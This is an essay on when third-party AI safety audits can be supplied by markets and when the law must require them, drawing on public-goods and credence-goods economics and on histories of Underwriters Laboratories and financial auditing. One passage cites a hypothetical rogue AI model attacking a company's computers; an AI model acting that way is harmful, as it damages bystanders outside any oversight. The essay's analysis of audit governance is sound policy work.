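# When third-party AI safety audits can be provided privately, and when the state must require them

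## What an AI safety audit is and when a market can supply it

In an AI safety audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard, using more than public information. The idea comes from older trades. Accountants check company books and laboratories test electrical appliances, and the public relies on their findings without seeing the evidence. The practice is new in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI still rest on public information and on products anyone can use. Developers who give assessors more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

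Somebody has to pay for an audit, and somebody has to want it to be honest. Developers, customers, insurers or donors will sometimes do both voluntarily, but in other cases nobody will unless the law requires it. Between the 1950s and the early 1980s, economists worked out much of what distinguishes these cases, in work on national defence, car repairs and boxes of apples.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

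An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a hundred computer networks with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks into. Verification is narrower: it means finding out whether one particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power that went into training a model. An audit draws on both and also looks at the company. (Brundage and colleagues stretch the word "evaluation" to cover measurements of the company as well. The narrower sense keeps tests and audits apart.)

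An audit should cover the developer as well as the model, because a model can do well on every test while its developer remains unsafe. Thieves may be able to copy the model. Staff may be using a more dangerous version internally that no outsider has tested, or managers may be overruling the safety team to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. They also insist on a meaningful standard to audit against, because confirming that a company follows its own weak policy tells outsiders very little.

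### Four arrangements

An auditor is any outside body that carries out an audit, and it can be private or public. The audit can be voluntary for the developer or required by law. A legal requirement to be audited is a mandate, whoever the auditor is. These two distinctions give four arrangements, all of which are in use somewhere.

Auditors can be private or public, and either kind can work with or without a legal mandate. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee without a mandate. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes this testing as a way for good manufacturers to distinguish themselves from inferior ones. Private accountants audit under a mandate, since the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies in the United States to file audited accounts every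 year. Among public testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before release without a mandate, relying on the developers' cooperation, while local health boards inspect restaurant kitchens under a mandate.

Whether the state should require audits is a separate choice from who should perform them. People tend to confuse the two, so an argument for compulsory audits turns into an argument about government inspectors. Doubts about civil servants' technical skill are a reason to object to government testers, but not to mandatory audits by private firms.

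A law can also encourage audits without requiring them, by making it more expensive to go without one. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* describes an Ohio bill under which a developer that chooses to submit to an approved private auditor would earn a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume the developer had been careful unless the injured party showed otherwise.

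### What an audit produces, and which parts a market can sell

People are less likely to pay for something they would get anyway. Economists call a benefit excludable if its supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. The modern theory of public goods starts with Paul Samuelson's 1954 analysis of goods that are not rival. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by James Buchanan, gives the definition that became orthodox. A pure public good is equally available to everyone in the community, extra users add no cost, and nobody can be kept from using it, which Buchanan describes using Richard Musgrave's term "exclusion".

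Buchanan thought the definition very restrictive. In his 1965 article on clubs, quoted in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), he observed that few if any goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness. People can keep others out of many of the things they share. Members of a swimming club, for example, split the cost of a pool, swim in it together without using it up, and keep everybody else out. Goods fall into four kinds, depending on whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people can be excluded.

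| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves just as much |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers can keep non-payers out** | Private good: a loaf of bread; a week of an auditor's time | Club good: an uncrowded pool; a safety certificate |
| **Suppliers cannot keep non-payers out** | Common resource: fish in the open sea; the good name of audits in general | Public good: national defence; a lower risk of an AI disaster |

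The reputation of audits is a common-pool resource, because careful auditors can't stop lax ones from benefiting from the trust they have built, and the lax auditors gradually deplete that trust.

An AI safety audit yields benefits in several of these cells at once, and much confusion about who will pay for it comes from treating it as a single product. One benefit is private advice to the developer. An auditor finds a flaw, and the developer fixes it before it causes an expensive incident. Brundage and colleagues cite the British and American pre-release tests, in which outsiders found safety problems that developers then fixed. They add that outsiders offer some protection against groupthink, the tendency of a close team to stop voicing doubts. A sensible developer will pay for this advice without being required to, but only up to what the incident would have cost the developer itself,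 which may be a small part of what it would have cost everyone.

The audit may also yield a certificate. One developer holding a certificate does not stop others from holding it, and the auditor can refuse it to those that fail or do not pay, so for developers it works like membership of a club. Brundage and colleagues expect certificates to help developers win contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries, and to give insurers a basis for setting prices. They also say that without credible certificates, careful developers bear the cost of being careful while others make the same claims for less, a problem economists call adverse selection.

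Auditors struggle to exclude readers who don't pay, because anyone can use a verdict once it is public. Dranove and Jin cite an argument that even a restaurant guide struggles to charge its readers, because people who never bought the guide can see the queue outside a restaurant it praised. This is one reason the party being examined often pays for the certificate, which gives the examiner a conflict of interest.

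The remaining benefits are lower risk for everybody and knowledge that spreads through the industry. Suppose an audit prevents the theft of a model that criminals would have used to attack a hospital. The patients benefit, but they may never have heard of the developer, and no auditor could charge them. An auditor who works with several developers also sees patterns that none of them sees alone and can carry a remedy from one to the next. Brundage and colleagues note that this works fully only if most developers take part, and that otherwise the responsible ones bear costs while the weakest continue to expose the public to risk.

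So a market left to itself provides only as much public safety as comes from audits bought for the advice and the certificate. Donors who care about strangers can fund more audits, but a donation does not oblige any developer to let an auditor in.

### Why buyers cannot judge an audit

The market for audit certificates works properly only if the people who read them can tell a good audit from a bad one. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished between goods that buyers can judge by inspection and goods that they can judge by use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Repairs are the typical case, because a car's owner can tell that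 it runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can exploit this: doing too little, doing more than the problem requires, or doing a small job and charging for a large one. They cite a Swiss study which found the average person one third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The difference suggests that patients are less likely to have unnecessary surgery when they, or someone in their family, can judge the advice.

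The main danger with AI safety audits is that the auditor does too little, because a shallow audit and a thorough one can end in the same certificate. Waiting to see whether an accident happens doesn't help the certificate's reader much either. If a severe accident has a one per cent chance of occurring in a given year, a developer with a worthless audit will usually get through the year without an accident. Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem in hospital rankings, where scores built on averages often rest on too few cases to be precise. The problem is milder there because hospitals have deaths to count every year.

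The incentives are worse for an AI safety audit than for a car repair. The car owner pays the mechanic and suffers if the repair is bad, so at least the buyer wants good work. An audit certificate is paid for by the developer but relied on by other people, so the developer may be content with a shallow audit.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of credence goods, prices can keep experts honest under a few conditions. Customers must be alike, and it must be costly to get the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another. The condition that carries over best to audits is that either the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided or the expert is liable for providing too little. For audits, this would mean either published evidence of what the auditor examined or damages when a shallow audit misses what a proper one would have found. Without either, there is little reason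 to expect the price of a certificate to reflect the work behind it.

### When silence signals bad news

The strongest economic argument against compulsory audits is that good firms will reveal their quality voluntarily, and everyone can then draw conclusions about the rest. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells closed boxes holding anywhere from zero to 100 apples. He may not lie, but he may say nothing, or say something vague such as "at least six". A customer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. A customer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers foresee this and tell the whole truth. Grossman deliberately chose a monopolist with no repeat customers because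 such a seller has the most to gain from hiding something.

The same logic applies when there are many sellers, and economists call the process unraveling. Suppose five AI developers hold audit results that would be worth $10m, $20m, $30m, $40m and $50m to them if customers knew the results. While all five keep quiet, customers treat each as average, worth $30m. The developers at $40m and $50m therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, the average of the silent ones falls to $20m, so the developer at $30m publishes too. The remaining two average $15m, so the developer at $20m also publishes. Only the developer with the worst result is still silent, and customers can infer its result from that.

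Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who can withhold data but cannot falsify it. Write θ for the quality of the product, x for the salesman's data and r(x) for what he chooses to report. He could always reveal everything, so his chosen report must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion as the full data would:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

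Both sides have the same average over all the data the salesman might have had. That average is E[θ], the buyer's estimate before hearing anything, because a buyer who reasons correctly is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average. Since one side is never smaller than the other, the two must be equal, except possibly in cases with zero probability. The salesman therefore gains nothing by hiding anything. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium "extreme skepticism".

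If AI customers behaved this way, developers with good deep audits would publish them, customers would assume the worst about developers that didn't, and a mandate would only add costs. But Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, and several are doubtful for AI safety.

One assumption is that sellers know their own quality. A developer that has never had a deep audit may not know how safe its systems are, and buyers may be unable to tell it apart from a developer with something to hide. Another assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. When it is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose, so those that stay silent include middling sellers as well as bad ones. How much this matters for AI is open to dispute. *Required Evaluations* (2024), a chapter on AI accountability by the US government agency NTIA, cites comments from the US Chamber of Commerce,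 which put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and from another group, which thought the expense modest compared with the cost of development. A third assumption is that quality runs along a single scale, but an AI developer can be good at preventing theft and bad at preventing misuse.

Buyers also have to notice what sellers leave out. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have not usually shown their hygiene reports until regulators made them, and customers kept eating there anyway. Milgrom's theorem requires a buyer who can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable. The buyer expects this and assumes the unreported results are less favourable, so the buyer is not exactly fooled but still loses the detail.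 A developer that has run hundreds of evaluations and summarises twenty for a busy customer is in a similar position.

The most damaging assumption seems to be that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality. Better tests and better-informed customers could fix many of the other problems. But if an improvement only prevents harm to people who neither sell nor buy the product (a negative externality), a customer may understand an audit perfectly and still offer nothing extra for it. The customer can still infer something from a seller's silence, but only about a quality the customer would not pay for anyway.

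Compulsory disclosure may not always be an improvement. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical result that when sellers withhold information only because disclosing it is costly, a mandate produces more disclosure than is worth having. They also warn that a drug company that must publish every finding may run fewer studies of side effects, and that hospitals with public death rates may avoid the sickest patients. An AI developer required to publish every evaluation could likewise run fewer of them.

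### A quick audit and a deep one

A hypothetical example shows how measurement and third-party harm interact. Suppose a quick audit costs $1m and prevents no harm to outsiders, while a deep audit costs $10m and prevents $100m of expected harm to them. Society would gain from spending the extra $9m on the deep audit, but the developer compares only each audit's cost with the money its certificate brings in.

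| What customers know and pay | Gain from quick audit | Gain from deep audit | Developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart; either certificate is worth $5m | $4m | –$5m | Quick |
| Can tell them apart; the deep one is worth $15m | $4m | $5m | Deep |
| Can tell them apart but do not bear the harm; the deep one is worth $7m | $4m | –$3m | Quick |

The deep audit costs $9m more than the quick one, so the developer buys it only if the deep certificate is worth at least $9m more to the developer. The $100m is not part of that comparison. In the first row, customers might gladly pay for a deep audit but cannot tell it from a quick one, so a better way of measuring audits could fix the market. In the third row, customers can tell the difference but do not care much about it, so better measurement would not help.

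Liability can make the developer take the missing $100m into account. Suppose courts make it pay some fraction of the harm it causes. In the third row, the deep audit becomes the better buy once that fraction passes 7 per cent, because 7 per cent of $100m covers the $7m gap between a $4m gain and a $3m loss. In the first row the gap is $9m, so the threshold is 9 per cent. Liability can therefore work even where customers cannot tell the audits apart, but the developer must be able to.

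Liability works less well when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose the $100m represents a one per cent chance of a $10bn disaster, which the deep audit would remove, and the developer has $500m in assets. The developer can lose no more than $500m, whatever the judgment against it, so the deep audit saves it one per cent of that, or $5m. Liability therefore raises its gain from the deep audit from –$3m to $2m, which is still less than the $4m it gains from the quick one. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because its assets are too small to pay for the damage it could do.

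On the same figures, a mandate can fail if the law merely requires "an audit" and regulators are no better than customers at telling the two kinds apart, because the developer then complies by buying the quick one. One commenter told NTIA that markets, if they have any effect, probably favour lax audits, and wanted government to help secure auditors' independence. Another, Protofect, saw few reasons for companies to commission outside audits unless the law or their clients required them. The example suggests the two complaints need different remedies, since a legal requirement creates demand for audits but does not by itself make them deep.

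### Five points for every case

Whether private audits can work in a given industry depends on five factors, which apply as much to toasters and company accounts as to AI.

- Exclusion. If someone can withhold the main benefit from those who do not pay, there is something to sell. A certificate that opens a market to its holder is a strong case and a slightly lower risk of catastrophe for everyone is a hopeless one.
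- Measurement. Somebody other than the auditor has to be able to tell a careful audit from a careless one, before the fact or at least afterwards. This matters with a mandate as much as without one.
- Who bears the harm. When the customer is the person who gets hurt, the customer has reason to pay for safety. The more the harm falls on third parties, the less the price of a certificate reflects it.
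- Liability. Courts can turn harm to strangers into a cost for the developer, up to the limit of what it owns, and insurers then have a reason to ask for audits. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability rules, and that only governments can make those. Some proposals go the other way and offer a liability shield, which is legal protection from some or all damages claims in return for passing an audit.
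- Access. An auditor can vouch only for what it has seen. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reach model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, and they grade audits by "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At present, they say, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

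## Electrical goods: Underwriters Laboratories

American fire insurers began paying for tests of electrical goods in the 1890s, because they had to pay when a building burned down and could not tell which of the new devices were likely to start a fire. The laboratory they backed became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Its mark now appears on products from toasters to bulletproof vests. Admirers of free markets often cite UL as proof that safety certification can do without the state. Mises Daily's *What Keeps Us Safe?* (1996) calls it an "unsung hero of the market economy", which is a fair description of UL's first years but much less so of its later ones.

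### The insurers' laboratory

In 1892 the insurers of the Chicago World's Fair considered refusing to cover it, because its builders had run miles of untried wiring through halls made of plaster and jute. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected installations for Boston's fire insurers, and they wrote the policies at least partly because of what he found. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), a company history that draws on the work of the historian Scott Knowles, tells this story. Merrill had already asked the Boston insurers to set up a testing laboratory, but they had turned him down. With support from Chicago's insurers and some electrical manufacturers, he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau in 1894, in a room above the stables of a fire patrol station, with equipment that cost about $350.

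Merrill's first report, signed on 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and did not absorb water. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but found that it absorbed water and could not count as an insulator. In 1895 he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. They tested arc lamps, sockets, switches and wires, and soon also generators of acetylene, an explosive gas used for lighting.

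A single insurer would have had little reason to pay for this testing, since its rivals could have used the results too. The insurers therefore paid for it together through their trade associations. They also had reason to pool the work because engineers in different cities were issuing conflicting reports on acetylene. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, concentrated the testing in Chicago. The Chicago bureau took the name Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) when it incorporated in 1901, and in 1903 the Board funded a proper building for it. UL published its first safety standard that same year, for tin-clad fire doors, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*.

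### From standard to label

UL added a label in 1906. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) is the fullest early account of how products qualified for the label. UL authorised and copyrighted the study, so it is more reliable on UL's procedures than on its faults.

UL first drew up a written minimum standard with the manufacturers. The standard for one common type of armoured cable required the armour to stay closed after a minute under 150 pounds of tension, and described the testing apparatus in detail. A manufacturer applied for a test, sent in samples and paid the fee. UL's engineers then tried to reproduce the worst treatment the product might receive. They operated a batch of switches 6,000 times. On a new hot-air hand dryer they tied down the foot switch, as if somebody had left a bucket on it, to see whether anything nearby would catch fire. In 1916 the average test took a month,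 and about half of all products passed. Before UL approved a product, a council of outside experts, many of them insurance men, reviewed the engineers' findings.

A good sample proves little about the thousands of copies that follow it, as Merrill told the National Fire Protection Association in 1914 in a speech reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012). He said that 60 per cent of UL's work by then took place outside the laboratory and that its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories. As Brearley describes it, an engineer first checked that the factory could make the product as tested. UL then wrote a handbook of checks for the local inspector, gave the manufacturer a copy, and released the first labels only after the first batch had passed. Inspectors returned regularly, sometimes unannounced. The manufacturer could not alter the design, even to improve it, without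 consulting UL. In some industries UL also retested articles that had been in use for months or years. A manufacturer whose goods fell below the standard lost the right to use the label.

Manufacturers could learn things about their own plants from these visits. One owner with twelve plants under inspection thought the visits were unnecessary, because his own specifications were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors found that some of his plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. He needed three years to fix everything. As the previous section noted, the theory that good firms will reveal their quality assumes that they know it, but this owner did not know that his plants were failing to meet his specifications.

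### What UL could withhold and what it could measure

The UL mark is a certification mark, a kind of trademark that its owner lets other companies put on goods that meet a standard. UL can refuse the mark to any company that has not submitted to its tests and paid for them, even if the company's goods are safe. But it cannot stop manufacturers from reading its published standards and building to them without paying. So UL made its money by selling permission to use the mark, and its standards spread well beyond its customers.

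Brearley describes a 1922 Brooklyn auction that gives a rough idea of what that permission was worth. Electrical dealers asked whether a case of receptacles was "approved". The auctioneer said yes, and the lot sold for $10 a hundred. When the buyer found that UL had never listed them, the auctioneer had to put them up again, and the best bid was $4. One auction is weak evidence, but manufacturers generally wanted the label too. UL issued about 50 million labels in 1915 and about 50 million a month by 1922.

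The mark also depended on tests that had definite results and that others could repeat. At the factory, UL's inspectors put coils of rubber-covered wire in a tank of water and applied 1,500 volts, and the water bubbled violently if the insulation was cracked. Merrill said in 1914 that UL got identical results whether it tested a switch in Chicago or in New York. A rival laboratory with the same apparatus could therefore have caught UL passing bad wire. Insurers could also check UL's work against their own claims, since overheated appliances were causing thousands of fires a year. Both checks are weaker for auditors of frontier AI developers.

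### How manufacturers came to pay

Manufacturers gradually replaced insurers as UL's main source of funding. By 1912 they were already paying most of its running costs. That year, the president of the National Board of Fire Underwriters told its members that the Board had paid for UL's buildings and plant, and that UL charged inventors and manufacturers their share of the operating expenses (his address appears in Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 49*). UL separated its finances from the Board in 1917 and has relied on manufacturers' fees since then.

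Both sides had reasons to want the split. A fire hose maker had sued the Board in December 1911, alleging that it was a monopoly in restraint of trade. The insurers also wanted to stay out of disputes over test results. Merrill disliked press notices that made UL look dependent on the insurers.

The split left UL with the conflict of interest described in the previous section, in which the company being examined pays the examiner. In one crude instance, a grateful manufacturer gave four UL engineers a thousand-dollar watch each. They handed the watches to Merrill, who made the manufacturer take them back. An authorised history would tend to include a story like this, so the way UL was set up is better evidence of why the label kept its value.

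Manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, so UL did not lose its fee by failing one. A manufacturer who disliked a verdict probably had few alternatives to UL. UL also had to keep the confidence of insurers, who used its label to judge risks and would have had little use for it if it stopped predicting fires. Although manufacturers had taken over paying for the tests, insurers, who lost money in fires, still had a large say in the verdicts. UL's chairman from 1921 to 1938 was a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, and insurers remained prominent on the councils that approved its findings.

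### How the law came to require listing

No law required the tests of 1894. Owners who wanted a good insurance rate had reason to use approved equipment, and that incentive was enough to get UL started. By 1923, public officials were relying on UL's label too. Brearley explains that contractors had to follow an electrical code with explicit standards for materials, and that a city inspector checked their work. The inspector could see whether a wire was in the right place but could not judge its rubber insulation, so he looked for the label. Contractors bought labelled goods to satisfy him, and wholesalers stocked those goods because contractors would buy them.

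The bidders at the Brooklyn auction were dealers, and some of the extra $6 they offered for approved receptacles must have reflected what inspectors would accept, because the label had become a convenient way to comply with public rules. Nobody can now tell how much extra buyers would have paid for the label without any rules.

The federal government went further in the 1970s, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required independent testing for certain workplace equipment. Its rules named UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with roots in insurance, in 23 provisions, 13 of which mentioned no other laboratory. For example, a vehicle transporting explosives could carry only fire extinguishers that one of the two had listed or approved. For such products, the UL mark was close to a legal requirement, and the law protected UL from most competitors.

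In 1973, OSHA wrote a procedure for accrediting other laboratories but never put it into effect. MET, a testing company in Baltimore, sued. OSHA settled in 1983 and admitted the following January that it had created "an OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", according to In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath*. When OSHA still did not issue the new rule, MET went back to court, and in December 1987 a judge gave the government 120 days to finish it.

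The final rule, in the Federal Register (1988), took out the two names but kept the duty to use tested equipment. Any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" could now do the testing if OSHA approved it for that type of product. To be recognised, a laboratory must

- have the staff, equipment and written procedures for each kind of product it tests,
- inspect production at the factory and check how its mark is used in the field,
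- be completely independent of the makers and sellers of the products, and of the employers who have to use them, and
- produce unbiased reports and handle complaints fairly.

UL did not fight to keep its privilege, and its representative told the hearing to "take it out." OSHA recognised UL temporarily, for five years, after which UL had to apply for renewal like anyone else. A rival, ETL, won recognition in 1989. Thirty years later Intertek, which now owns ETL's business, counted 19 recognised organisations.

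The state requires this testing but does little of the work itself. OSHA examines the private laboratories that test the extinguishers. It can rely on them because the standards are public and the tests repeatable, so an official can check whether a laboratory is able to carry out a given test and has done so properly. Competing laboratories work to recognised standards, so they have less room to win customers by being lenient.

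The rule covers only certain workplace equipment. A household toaster falls outside it, and its manufacturer may want the UL mark only because shops and customers want it. So there is a private market for the mark alongside the compulsory one. But we can't tell from UL's history whether the private market alone would have produced the same coverage, because the two have existed together for most of the past century.

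### When the buyer is not the one who gets hurt

Supporters of private AI auditing often cite UL as a precedent. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that they have misread it. He says UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and he thinks this still works because the people who buy an electrical product are usually the people it could injure, which gives its manufacturer a reason to pay for serious testing. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on third parties, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect them. Weil's example is a rogue AI model that attacks a company's computers without harming its own developer or user.

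His conclusion seems right, but the early history suggests a different explanation for UL's success. Brearley thought that ordinary users could not judge electrical hazards and were mostly unaware of what UL did for them. The pressure on manufacturers came from insurers, inspectors and contractors. The harm could also extend beyond the buyer, because fire spreads. The Chicago fire of 1871, which probably began with a lantern in a barn, destroyed more than 17,500 buildings.

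Fire insurers still bore much of the cost of that kind of harm to neighbours, because they insured the neighbours as well. By the early 1920s the companies behind UL carried about $80 billion of fire cover across the country. If a faulty switch burned down a shop and then the rest of the street, they would pay for much of the damage to both. As a group, they therefore had a reason to prevent damage that the buyer of the switch could ignore, and they could charge more to insure buildings with unapproved wiring.

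The harm from asbestos fell on people outside both groups. The asbestos in Merrill's first report really was fireproof, and UL's work helped make it popular in houses and schools. It later killed people who had inhaled it while mining it, manufacturing with it or tearing it out. UL's history says asbestos also saved many lives by stopping fires, which may well be true. But fire insurers had asked whether the material burned, and they were not liable for lung disease among asbestos miners.

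Frontier AI would need a group that, like the fire insurers, bears the losses of bystanders and has enough power over developers to insist on tests. Weil would create one by legally requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Without such a group, a UL for AI could still sell certificates for the harms that customers suffer themselves. A company that lets an AI agent handle its payments will lose its own money if the agent goes wrong, so it might pay more for one that has passed a hard test.

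## Company accounts before and after compulsory audits

In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business. Lenders and shareholders lose money when those accounts are false, and they can refuse to lend or invest until the accounts have been audited. The fire insurers behind UL were in a similar position. Most companies listed on the British and American stock exchanges paid for audits before the law required them. Audits missed large frauds both before and after they became compulsory.

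### Audits without a legal duty

After a run of company frauds, Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors and let those auditors inspect the books at any reasonable time. The requirement did not work well. Shareholders had to choose at least one auditor, but nothing in the Act ensured that he was independent or competent, according to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper written for a British inquiry into the audit market. In 1856 Parliament made the audit optional by moving it into a set of model rules that a new company could adopt or ignore. Audits became compulsory again for most companies only in 1900.

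Many companies, perhaps most, did without the model audit rules in the meantime. Companies listed on a stock exchange, which needed money from strangers, behaved differently. Of the 943 companies listed in 1886 whose auditors are known, 725 (77 per cent) used professionally qualified accountants. Some of the other listed companies may have had no auditor.

In *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, Watts and Zimmerman (1983) also drew on much older episodes, dating back to the English merchant guilds of the eleventh century. They argued that firms took up auditing because it made managers more credible to the people whose money they looked after. Their critics reply that companies also bought audits to get professional advice or to head off stricter regulation. If so, some of these "voluntary" audits were partly a response to the threat of a law.

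The American figures are better. The economist George Benston found that certified public accountants audited 82 per cent of a sample of 333 New York Stock Exchange companies in 1926, and 94 per cent of a sample of 508 by the time Congress was debating the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The exchange caused some of the increase. From April 1932 it asked companies applying for a listing to promise annual audits, with exceptions only for certain railways (Wiesen, 1978, *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*). Although the exchange was a private body, it could compel companies to be audited by keeping them off its market if they refused.

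Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues looked beyond the New York exchange in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (2021). They used software to extract audit statements from the annual reports of 1,528 companies. Fewer than 30 per cent of the companies had an auditor in 1900, and about 80 per cent had one in 1933. They estimate that the 1934 mandate added at most another 8 percentage points. The sample includes only companies whose reports survive in two archives, which may favour companies that took reporting seriously, but this seems unlikely to reverse the result.

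### Why investors could insist

Managers know more about a company than its investors do, and they can use that knowledge to hide losses. Investors know this and charge for the risk. Suppose lenders believe that one in ten unaudited borrowers is hiding losses and will repay nothing. Ignoring ordinary interest, a lender who wants to get back £100,000 on average must ask each borrower for about £111,100. If an audit cuts the share of bad borrowers to one in twenty, the lender can ask for about £105,300. An honest borrower saves about £5,800 and will buy the audit if it costs less than that.

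Lenders can get companies to have their accounts audited without government involvement. A lender can refuse a loan to an unaudited company or charge it more, so companies that skip the audit can be denied the reward for having one. The lender also loses money if the audit is bad, so it has reason to care who the auditor was.

A company pays its own auditor, so its managers may pressure the auditor. Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that a large auditor would resist, because giving in to one client would risk losing the others. An auditor with 200 clients of equal size gets half a per cent of its income from each, so keeping one dishonest client is worth little compared with the income it could lose if the others found out.

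Companies before 1934 seem to have chosen auditors with this in mind. Bourveau and colleagues found that these companies favoured audit firms with many clients and little dependence on any one of them, and firms that specialised in their industry. If anything, these traits mattered more before the mandate than after it. So investors could apparently judge something about the auditor, even though an audit is a credence good. A company that must have an audit may also care less about who does it.

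### British companies that could drop the audit

In 2004 the British government raised the turnover below which a private company needs no audit from £1m to £5.6m. Thousands of companies that had needed an audit in 2003 could now choose whether to have one, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare compulsory and voluntary audits.

Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, followed 5,139 of these companies. In the first year, 3,440 of them (67 per cent) kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it. Those that kept it were audited in both 2003 and 2004, and the only difference was that lenders could now see that they had chosen the audit. Their credit ratings improved, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance.

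The ratings of the companies that dropped the audit got significantly worse. Nobody was checking their accounts any more, and they had shown that they preferred not to have them checked. The fall in their ratings combines both effects, so it is weaker evidence about signalling than the rise in the other companies' ratings.

A compulsory audit cannot provide this signal, because every company must have one. A lender comparing two audited companies in 2003 could not tell which would have chosen not to be audited. The signal also requires an audit to be less attractive to a weak company than to a sound one. Both may pay similar fees, but a company with something to hide also risks exposure.

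Judging by their audit fees, the two groups seem to have behaved differently even under the mandate. Lennox reports in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for Singapore's accountants, that in 2003 the companies that later dropped the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, while those that kept it paid £5,680. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for company size and choice of audit firm. The companies that later dropped the audit had apparently bought as little auditing as the law allowed, as the first section's example of a quick and a deep audit would lead us to expect.

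The study does not show that society was better off without the mandate. An upgrade shows only that the rating agency saw a company's choice to keep its audit as a good sign. Some of the gains to companies that kept their audits may also have come at the expense of those that did not, since a lender who can tell the two groups apart will charge the first less and the second more. That benefits the economy only if the money then goes to better borrowers.

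When the audit exemption threshold rose again, to £10.2m, the credit reference agency Graydon warned that companies dropping the audit would find credit harder to get (*Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy*, Accountancy Age, 2016). Graydon had an interest in companies keeping the audit, because agencies like it use audited accounts that other people have paid for.

A law requiring AI audits would have the same drawback, because customers would no longer learn anything from the fact that a developer had agreed to one. The drawback is smaller if the law sets only a minimum, because a careful developer can still stand out by buying a more thorough audit, provided customers can tell the difference.

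### Who could sue a careless auditor

In the 1920s the accountants Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer whose books included made-up debts owed by customers. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on those accounts to lend the importer money, and lost it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the auditors did not owe a duty of ordinary care to a lender with whom they had no contract. Outsiders could sue for fraud, or for carelessness so gross that it suggested fraud. The court thought any wider liability was a matter for the legislature.

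Congress acted two years later. The Securities Act of 1933 let buyers of newly issued securities sue the auditor of the prospectus for negligence, even without a contract with him. William O. Douglas, who helped to draft the Act and later sat on the Supreme Court, wrote that it gave these buyers at least as much protection as Ultramares had sought as a creditor. But the Act did not help a bank that had lent on the basis of a company's ordinary annual accounts. British law also limits outsiders' claims. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditor generally owes no duty to investors who rely on the audit when buying the company's shares. Since 2006, auditors have also been able to agree a cap on their liability with the company.

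Liability changed what auditors wrote. A standard form of report, published in 1934 after talks between the New York exchange and the accountants, replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion". Bourveau and colleagues found that audit statements grew about 50% longer in these years and offered less assurance. The push to lower expectations intensified after the Ultramares case, before the 1933 Act extended anyone's liability. The time between the end of a company's financial year and the auditor's signature, a crude measure of effort, did not clearly change. An AI auditor facing lawsuits might also respond first by hedging its report.

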